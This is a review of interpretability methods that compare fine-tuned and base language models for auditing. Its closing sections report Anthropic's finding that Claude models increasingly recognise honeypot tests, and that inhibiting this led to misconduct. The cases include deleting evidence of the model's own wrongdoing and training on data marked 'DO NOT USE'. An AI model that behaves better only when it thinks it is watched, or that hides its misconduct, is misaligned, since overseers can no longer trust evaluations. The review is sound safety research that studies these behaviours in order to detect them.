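In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 different tasks. While a language model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its KV cache. They let the fine-tuned model read the prompt, then had the base model write the answer using the fine-tuned model's cache. They also did the reverse.

The base model generally took on trained habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The fine-tuned model mostly lost these habits when it used the base model's cache. But the fine-tuned model's cache did not transfer the trained abilities to extract records into a data format or parse sentences into formal structures, and it only partly transferred the ability to turn Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

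Loos and Eberle suggest that, for the habits, the update acts like steering written into the prompt, which activates something the base model can already do. The abilities needed the updated weights while the model was writing. This fits the idea that whether fine-tuning reuses circuits or creates new ones depends on what was trained. It doesn't show that the abilities use new circuits, because a strengthened old circuit would also have to run during writing. The division between habits and abilities was also less clear with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, when the models relied less on the cache.

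In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one unwanted habit through successive stages of training. Chat models often abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these switches. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The team then copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the chat model. The chat model followed hints about as often as before, so training had not put the habit into those weights.

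Most base models already followed hints when the question came as plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon, and comparing them with chat-trained models in that format made it wrongly appear that chat training had created the habit. Training the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

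A final stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, usually made hints more effective. In two model families, Gupta and colleagues ran the model from before this stage with the later model's attention patterns in six middle layers, and vice versa. For hints that suggested an answer, this moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. The first control cast doubt on this result, because in one family some random sets of layers moved the models just as far. Those sets included the layer with the circuit's main output head. In a second round, 20 random sets per family that avoided the circuit's layers each moved the models less than 30 per cent of the way. The team set the rules for this round before running it, but noticed the problem only after seeing the first results.

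### Changes that nobody tests for

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied four models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and judging the sentiment of reviews. The layers whose attention patterns and activations changed most were not the layers with the most components that mattered for the task. To find the components that matter, a researcher therefore has to start from a task, with prompts and a score for the answers. Even then, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that the results can depend on the score and on the kind of intervention.

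Within the chosen task, a circuit comparison can support an unusually specific claim about mechanism. It can show that particular heads do a particular job, and that copying their output into the other model carries over the improvement. But Prakash and colleagues chose box tracking because earlier work had shown that fine-tuning can improve it. Their comparison could not have revealed whether arithmetic training also changed how Goat-7B gives medical advice, and a study of ChatGPT's arithmetic circuits would not have found the goblins. Finding such changes takes a method that doesn't require choosing a task in advance, such as comparing the two models' features. A circuit may not even cover the behaviours closest to the one tested. The heads that make models follow hints in multiple-choice questions play only a modest part when models defer in the same way in free-form answers.

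## Traces of narrow fine-tuning in activations on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which needs neither a chosen task nor the training data. It uses the previously described bias towards the training subject, which appears even when the model processes unrelated text.

### From two models to five vectors

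Minder and colleagues ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 texts from a general pretraining collection. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged the results separately for each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [hⱼ(fine-tuned, xₙ) − hⱼ(base, xₙ)], with N = 10,000

Here xₙ is the n-th text and h is an activation. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the text and leaves the shift that the update adds regardless of the text. The result is five vectors of unlabelled numbers, and the lens provides three ways to interpret them.

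The quickest is the logit lens. A language model's last step rescales the final layer's activation and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix W, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step directly to the difference vector:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄ⱼ))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The method works only to the extent that the middle layer represents words the same way the last layer does.

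Patchscope avoids this assumption by letting the remaining layers process the vector. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt in which words repeat, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer activation with λδ̄ⱼ, where λ sets the strength. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat the word that the last position represents, so the tokens it predicts next serve as labels for the vector.

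Because the example words in the prompt also influence the prediction, Minder and colleagues used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. They tried 30 values of λ and had a language model choose the one that gave the largest coherent group of tokens. Picking the best of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful, so they also applied Patchscope to each model's average activations, without subtracting one from the other. The differences gave many more relevant tokens than the averages did. At the best position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of training.

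For the third reading, the researchers steered the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled δ̄ⱼ at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the largest scale at which a grader still judged at least eight of ten answers coherent.

### What the vectors revealed about the baking model

For the Gemma 3 1B model trained on false baking advice, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52 per cent. The tokens "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. An agent based on GPT-5 formed the hypothesis quoted earlier, "technical culinary instruction", from these tokens and from steered answers such as the barista joke.

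Its grade of 3 requires identifying the exact topic and at least one implanted fact in general terms. The documents contained seven key facts, including using a quarter cup of vanilla extract and cooling the cake in the freezer. Stating one of them exactly would have earned a 4. The vectors showed the subject and the documents' professional tone, but not that the advice was false. This is probably because every document is about expert baking, but no single fact dominates all of them.

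Activations from other models revealed more about their fine-tuning. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent scored 5. When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained on risky financial advice, its joke began "Triple the risk to make returns?", and the agent scored 5 on this model too.

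### How much the lens helped

The full test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Each type of organism had its own grading scale.

| Type of model organism | Number | Enough for a 2 | Needed for a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts from synthetic documents | 20 | The rough topic | Over 75% of the facts in general terms and at least 25% exactly |
| Harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | 6 | The topic, or that the advice is peculiar | The topic, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
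| Love of cats from number sequences | 1 | Anything about animals | Love of a specific animal |
| Taboo, a game of hinting at a secret word | 6 | A guess close to the word | The game and the word |

The agent with the lens could send up to five prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. The chat-only agents had no lens results, but they saw the models' normal answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. The agent with the lens scored at least 2 for 91 per cent of the organisms and at least 4 for 30 per cent, compared with 39 and 1 per cent for the best chat-only agent. When it could send no prompts, the agent with the lens still reached these scores for 82 and 24 per cent of the organisms.

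Minder and colleagues report in their abstract that the lens made the agent more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. These ratios appear to come from dividing 91 by 39 and 30 by 1. They compare how often the agents reached a given grade, so they don't mean the explanations contained 30 times as much detail.

The second ratio is also unreliable because its denominator is so small. One organism in 33 would be 3 per cent, so the 1 per cent presumably counts individual runs. With five runs per organism, that is one or two successes out of 165, and a few more successes by chance would have cut the ratio sharply. With a different agent, GPT-5 Chat, 60 per cent of organisms reached a 4 with the lens and 6 per cent without, a ratio of ten. The ratio for the broad objective rose to about eight. The advantage of the lens is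 therefore well supported, but the figure of 30 is not a stable measure of its size.

Results also depended on what the model had learned. Chat-only agents did very well on the Taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game. The lens alone was enough to identify a trained love of cats. For the models trained on harmful advice, it revealed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases before the agent had sent any prompts. Much of the lens's overall advantage probably comes from the 20 false-fact models, because a chat-only agent has no reason to ask about baking, for example, and a false belief about cakes shows only when someone does.

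An auditor doesn't need the exact model that fine-tuning started from. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, which had never had chat training. The difference reflected both the chat training and the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent still did about as well. The trace doesn't depend on LoRA either, since full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger one. It was also present well beyond the first five tokens, although it generally weakened at later positions.

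### Overfitting to a shared subject

Minder and colleagues' evidence that the shift is overfitting to the documents' shared subject includes the ablation described earlier, in which they put back the base model's values along the shift. As a control, they did the same along the differences between activations at pairs of random tokens in chat text, which usually had almost no effect. These differences point in directions the model uses, so they are a stronger control than randomly chosen directions, most of which hardly affect what the model does in such a large space. Because the experiment measured the loss and not the model's answers, it shows that the shift helps the model predict text about baking, but leaves open whether the model needs the shift to answer "450°F".

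Mixing in unrelated text also tests this account, because the training data no longer share a subject. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent's average score exceeded 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, the steered answers were nearly as unrelated to the training documents as normal answers. In the models trained with the most web text, the ablation raised the loss on the training documents about half as much as before.

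This remedy can also weaken what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The score for how firmly a model held the false facts averages its results on multiple-choice questions, open questions and comparisons between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts removed the trace but also lowered this score. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept more of the false belief as the trace faded. An update can therefore implant a belief while leaving little trace that the lens can detect.

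Other remedies worked less well. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Removing the shift from the activations throughout fine-tuning left much of the trace in place, perhaps because the model could express the same bias in other directions. For models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary chats weakened the trace, but agents with the lens still scored higher than chat-only agents given 50 prompts. The harmful behaviour mostly survived the mixing, so it can't be just a side effect of training only on bad advice.

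### Why success on narrow models may not carry over

Developers rarely fine-tune a commercial chat model on a single subject. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to the chat training of three Qwen and Llama models and found no clear trace of it. The one apparent exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where Patchscope produced seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance". These might relate to chat, but nobody could tell without the training data.

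They also tried three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images. Each model's training data covered one field but was more varied than the false-fact documents. The trace almost disappeared, but an agent that only read the lens results still beat a chat-only agent that could send 50 prompts. When the first agent could also send five prompts, it lost this advantage. It often mentioned the right answer at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models. Sending "Tell me about this image" without an image would often have revealed the answer.

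These results cast doubt on tests of other methods that look inside models. If a new method correctly explains a model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject, its success doesn't show whether it found the mechanism behind the trained behaviour or picked up a constant activation bias that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into a model organism's training without losing the intended behaviour. If a method still works on such a model, the bias can't be the only reason.

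Even this is only a partial safeguard, because chat training changes many behaviours at once. The lens could have failed on chat training because the training leaves no constant shift, or because the shift combines too many changes for any single label to fit.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The three readings of the lens produce lists of tokens and strange snippets of text, which someone still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations instead. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and learns through a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation vᵢ to the oracle's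 own activation hᵢ at the matching placeholder:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The bars denote vector length. The formula scales each added vector to the length of the activation it is added to, so the oracle can also handle unfamiliar inputs such as the difference between two models' activations.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from.
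- In 336,000, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- In 64,000, it answers questions about the instructions that a chat model received at the start of a conversation.

The oracle was trained only on activations from the model before any fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, this training took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. An auditor can then use the oracle, without retraining it, on any fine-tuned version of the same model.

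Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on fine-tuned models whose secrets did not appear in the text the models were reading. One test used 20 Taboo models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers made 90 per cent of the training data general chat to avoid leaving an easily readable trace. They then asked each model for its word, collected its activations and asked the oracle to identify the secret. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

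A second test used models trained on texts about 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to use the activations to state facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 14 per cent, against 5 per cent for the same model without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Part of the gain might come from better guessing, because training could make an oracle more likely to name a popular food. Running the same oracle on the base model's activations for the same names would show how much guessing contributed. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models stated the facts more than 80 per cent of the time, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models had learned.

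Karvonen and colleagues also compared their oracles with the Activation Difference Lens. They fine-tuned six models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chats. The oracle received the activation differences for the first ten tokens of the barista request and answered "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A GPT-5 agent read ten such answers, questioned the models and gave its hypothesis. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5 with either method, slightly above chat-only agents. The oracle needed no tuning, whereas the lens needed about 100 trial answers to set its steering strength.

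A score of 2 means that the agent recognised the topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its subject. But the models still gave bad advice within their subjects, and an agent earns a 4 under the rules by naming the topic and noticing that something is unsafe. An agent that used the oracle's hint to ask for investment advice should have had a chance of noticing.

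### When an oracle's answer comes from somewhere else

An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything that the update changed. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles, and that the largest part of their training, predicting nearby text, encourages it. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes work out an answer without the activations. Text inversion can't explain correct answers about the Taboo words or the invented people's favourite foods, because these were not in the prompts. Those answers are better evidence that oracles can read the effects of an update than correct answers about a film review would be.

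Wrong answers are a bigger practical problem. In the same tests of the Qwen3 oracles, answers were often too vague to check, and when pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. Karvonen and colleagues had warned that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely signal doubt, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. An answer also doesn't show which part of the activation it came from, so an auditor can test it against the model's behaviour but learns nothing from it about the mechanism.

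*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tried to fix some of these faults with better conversational data, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection. In a LessWrong post of the same name, the team says the new oracles are marginally more capable and much more convenient to use. They expect larger gains from improving on the current task of predicting nearby text.

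## Features added by chat training and by a laboratory's post-training

The Activation Difference Lens, which gave no clear reading of chat training, averages all the changes into one vector per position. An alternative is to break each activation into separate features and compare those. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied feature labels to AuditBench's agent, do this in two steps. For an activation h, the autoencoder computes

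f = ReLU(W(enc) h + b(enc))

ĥ = W(dec) f + b(dec)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each fⱼ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W(dec) is that feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h, while a sparsity constraint keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* that the aim is to reduce superposition, in which an activation represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Training uses no information about what the features mean, and they are labelled only afterwards.

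### One dictionary for two models

Two autoencoders trained separately, one on each model, would produce two dictionaries whose entries don't correspond. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, credit the method to Lindsey and colleagues (2024). Its encoder takes in both models' activations for the same text and gives each feature one strength fⱼ. Each feature then has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

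ĥ(base) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

The original version minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its decoder vectors:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base decoder has no use and should shrink towards zero. The relative norm expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

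Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

If a feature has a chat norm of 0.9 and a base norm of 0.1, its relative norm is ½ (1 + 0.8/0.9), or about 0.94. Minder and colleagues call features with a relative norm above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chats. It produced 3,176 chat-only features, which earlier work had suggested were concepts introduced by fine-tuning. A base decoder of zero doesn't show that the base model lacks the concept, because the L1 penalty can produce a zero in two other ways.

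One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a single feature has strength 1 and its decoder would ideally have length c. The loss for a decoder of length d is (c − d)² + λd, which is lowest at d = c − λ/2, or at d = 0 if c is less than λ/2. If the ideal lengths are 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the relative norm would be 0.85, too low to count as chat-only. With λ = 0.6, the penalty shortens the decoders to 0.7 and 0, and the relative norm becomes 1.

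The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes the same concept with different features in the two models. If both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, one shared feature of strength f adds f × (1 + 1) to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature add f × 1 each, for the same total. The loss therefore does not favor the shared description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

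To expose both problems, they introduced a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ(chat) − h(base, xᵢ)‖²

They fit the chat model's activations in the same way and take the ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Dividing by β(chat) matters because even a chat-specific feature may overlap with other directions and so have a small positive β(base).

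This ratio doesn't distinguish the two problems, so the team computed it separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and for what it misses. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other features represent it. On 50 million tokens, many of the chat-only features had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of around 0.5. The team counted a feature as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2, and most of the chat-only features didn't meet these criteria. Crosscoders that another group trained independently showed similar effects.

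The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k features with the largest values of fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) and sets the rest to zero. A small base decoder no longer adds a penalty, so there is no pressure to shrink it. Duplicate features are now wasteful because they use two of the limited places for one concept.

The team set both crosscoders to use about 100 features per input. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only features than the original, but nearly all of them passed the latent-scaling test. Its 3,176 features with the highest relative norms also included more chat-specific features than the original 3,176 at every threshold. The relative norm is therefore a reasonable guide to what is specific to the chat model, but only if the training method doesn't itself push norms to zero.

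### What survived, and whether it matters

Many of the surviving features relate to things a chat model has to do and a web-text predictor doesn't. Some respond to requests to summarise or rephrase, and others to the requested length of an answer, missing information or users' false statements. One feature distinguishes questions about the model from similar questions about people, with a strength of 57 after "When were you scared?" but only 16 after "When are people scared?" Several features concern refusal and have different triggers. For example, one responds to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb.

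To test whether such features affect the chat model's output, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat decoder's contribution for a chosen set of features, and ran this hybrid activation through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model, which is zero when the two agree. If the chosen features capture what chat training changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

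The test used 512 chats. Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full answers and by 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The team split the 3,176 BatchTopK features in half by relative norm. The higher-norm half reduced the divergence near the start by 50 per cent, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, ranking by relative norm did not separate useful features from useless ones. Ranking by latent scaling did, and its top half worked nearly as well as the BatchTopK features, so some of the original chat-only features were real.

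This is causal evidence for about 1,600 features as a group, but it doesn't show that the label of any one of them is correct. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. The team also tried a simpler intervention, using the chat model's full activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as using the most chat-specific half of the features did. Much of what chat training changes thus seems to pass through a few positions, whatever features one uses to describe it.

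Even a feature that passes all these tests may not be new. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different texts. For example, the base model was trained on many refusals from the web, and might already have a direction for refusing that isn't active when someone asks for something harmful. This leaves open the question raised by the circuit studies of whether fine-tuning builds mechanisms or reuses them.

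Batra and colleagues separately measured changes in features' directions and changes in their activations, in language models that developers had trained further to handle images. They took published autoencoders for the original language models, trained them further on activations from the image-capable versions, and measured the angle between each feature's old and new directions. They then kept the features that responded to images from the quarter that had turned most. This cut-off selects a quarter of the features however little they have turned, so the selected features still needed a causal check.

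For that check, the team removed single directions from the activations at every layer. Removing the top features for spatial relations, such as "above" or "left of", lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 10.1 to 14.6 per cent on average, depending on the model. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 per cent. The team tested each feature on the questions that activated it most, which favoured large drops.

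### Looking for small changes

Crosscoders have a different problem with narrow fine-tuning. Leaving out a feature that is active on few texts and changes the activations only slightly adds little to the total reconstruction error, so training favors using the crosscoder's limited number of features for concepts that both models use all the time. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, observed this bias in artificial data with known true concepts. Their crosscoders always learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones.

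Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's decoder at zero there. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also wrongly flagged more features as exclusive. It also makes the relative norm useless as evidence, since a reserved feature has a norm of zero in the other model by design. They therefore tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. If the two models then behaved differently, they counted the feature as exclusive. They developed the method to compare models such as Llama and Qwen, neither of which was made by updating the other's weights.

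Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the idea to narrow fine-tuning. They set aside 20 per cent of the dictionary for features common to both models and used the remaining 80 per cent for differences, with fewer of these allowed to be active at a time. They also added a term to the loss that penalises errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

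delta loss = ‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

The sum includes only the features set aside for differences, so common features can't help lower this term. A small change in the activations now matters even if it hardly affects the total reconstruction error.

The team also changed the crosscoder's training data. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all these texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to reflect its training, so they give the crosscoder more examples of the difference between the models, even if nobody knows what that difference is. By default, the team also included the fine-tuning data when they had it. An auditor often would not have this data, but the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

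They tested the method on ten model organisms:

- two Llama models with implanted false facts, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas
- a Gemma model that hints at the secret word "gold"
- a Qwen model that acquired a love of cats from number sequences
- six Llama and Qwen models trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports

For each organism, they took the three difference features with the most extreme decoder norms, read the texts that activated them most, and steered with them. They found a feature connected to the fine-tuning in all ten organisms. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four when it could use 400 features at a time. When it could use 200, the paper gives counts of both four and five.

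The result for the cake model is more specific than "Culinary", which the lens gave. The texts that most strongly activated the model's main feature contained tokens such as "450", "butter" and "freezing", which match the implanted facts. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model with this feature, it agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Finding "450" among the top tokens would be less impressive, though, if the texts came from a collection that included the fine-tuning documents.

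Steering was less informative for some other models. For the "gold" model, steering produced riddles and refusals but never the secret word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the feature. Steering the base model with the cat feature made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. In models trained on bad medical advice, the main feature often produced risky financial suggestions, so a label based on the training topic would have been wrong. All six harmful-advice models had one feature that increased misbehaviour and another that affected refusals. These features resemble the "persona" features that other researchers used to explain why training on a narrow set of harmful examples causes misbehaviour in other areas.

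As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared an unmodified Llama model with an identical copy. They measure each norm as a share of the two norms' sum, so 0.5 means equal. All the difference features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference between identical models. This test is easy to pass, and a model fine-tuned on varied, harmless data would have been a more demanding control. The team also reports a false-positive rate of zero, but defines a false positive as a case where a method finds nothing useful in a model organism, which is normally called a miss. In one of the harmful-advice models, one of the three selected features had no measurable effect on misbehaviour.

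A language model that saw only the top texts and two steered answers scored about as well as the best reported results from the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and harmful advice, and worse on the love of cats. The lens's agent could also question the fine-tuned model, so this result favours the crosscoder. But the two methods may be detecting the same thing. Steering with the cake feature makes the model talk about ovens in answer to unrelated questions, as steering with the lens's average difference did. Comparing the directions of the two vectors would show whether the crosscoder found the mechanism for the false beliefs or the constant bias that narrow training leaves. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data would be a further test.

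### Comparing checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A company that trains its own model can compare snapshots saved during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety and capability report published with that model in 2025, describes an audit of the model's internals. Anthropic believes this is the first such audit of a leading language model before release. Part of the audit compares the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant.

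For this, Anthropic trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that the reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then ran the two snapshots it was comparing on several sets of prompts and ranked features by how much their average activation had grown. Four of the prompt sets tested for misconduct, for example with "honeypots", which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. The table shows where six features ranked on these sets, with a dash for any rank below the top ten.

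| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after field names in structured data | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic concentrated on the first four, which suggested that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as artificial. For the honeypots, the company measured activations only on the prompts, so the growth can't have come from the model writing that it was being tested. Activations hardly changed on ordinary web documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in features for the format of a conversation.

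People had already noticed that, as training went on, the model said more often that it was being tested, and they chose these four features because they fitted that observation. Rank alone would not have picked them out, since "Machine-generated text" ranked below the feature for colons on the honeypots, and the colon feature wouldn't support a theory of the model's conduct. The fit with the earlier observation makes the interpretation more plausible, but the list alone would not have led every reader to the same conclusion.

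A comparison of outputs supported it. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between two models' token scores:

amplified = new + α (new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 doubles its difference from the old model. Amplifying the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made the model describe honeypots as tests more often, and often earlier in its answer.

### Inhibiting the features that grew

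To test whether these features influence behaviour, Anthropic then steered the final model away from them at every token. It also steered the model away from six related features and from four vectors made by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario is fictional and statements that it is real.

Without steering, the model called the situation a test on more than 80 per cent of 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors reduced its mentions of testing. Inhibiting some of them also led to misconduct, on at most 8 or 9 per cent of prompts. Ten randomly chosen features, applied at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and produced no misconduct. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, at least for the feature vectors. The control is weaker for the four vectors made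 from contrasting prompts, because they had different lengths.

In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence of its own misconduct. When Anthropic inhibited a vector for being tested, the model worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The unsteered answer had not mentioned a test, so the vector might affect behaviour even when the model doesn't state any suspicion. Anthropic also considers a more mundane explanation, that the steering had damaged the model's reasoning.

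The effect varied a lot between tests. In tests of research sabotage, misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50. In tests of financial crimes it stayed at zero, although even without steering the model had called those scenarios tests only 10 per cent of the time. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than inhibiting random features did. In one of these conversations, the model trained on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this broke the rules, which suggests that steering had not simply confused it. Most of the failures involved going along with harmful instructions, and few looked like the model pursuing a goal of its own.

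Steering shows what a feature can do when someone changes it, so Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted natural variation in behaviour. It used the early snapshot, because the final model almost always mentioned testing, and sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among the answers that didn't mention testing, the four features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. If they were the main reason the model behaved well, they should have predicted misconduct much better.

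Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of test scenarios became more salient during training and explained some, but not all, of its good behaviour in tests. Even with the most effective vector inhibited, the final model misbehaved on fewer honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 per cent. The company suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles. It found no features for deception or secrecy that grew during training, but warned that this doesn't rule out deception.

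These experiments connect a change inside the model to a change in behaviour, which the ranking alone could not do. They don't establish how the features reduce misconduct, as Anthropic acknowledges, or which training data made the features grow. Repeated exposure to scenarios closely resembling the honeypots is a likely cause. Retraining the model without those scenarios and comparing the same features would test this.

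### Later Claude models

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the comparison and found a different pattern. On blackmail scenarios, a storytelling feature ranked second among those that had grown, while several features for harmful content had weakened. Anthropic guessed that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as low-stakes stories, but called the significance of the trends unclear. On tests where a user asks for help with deception, two of the three features that grew most were for prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in a model's input). The model may have learned to decline such requests by treating them like an attack.

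Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features across transcripts from reinforcement learning, and saw no substantial rise in the features for evaluation awareness or deception. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot and found a matching trend in behaviour. Without reasoning turned on, the snapshot mentioned being tested in 12.7 per cent of cases, against 26.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. A model can therefore become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less, and a feature's average activation need not follow either change.

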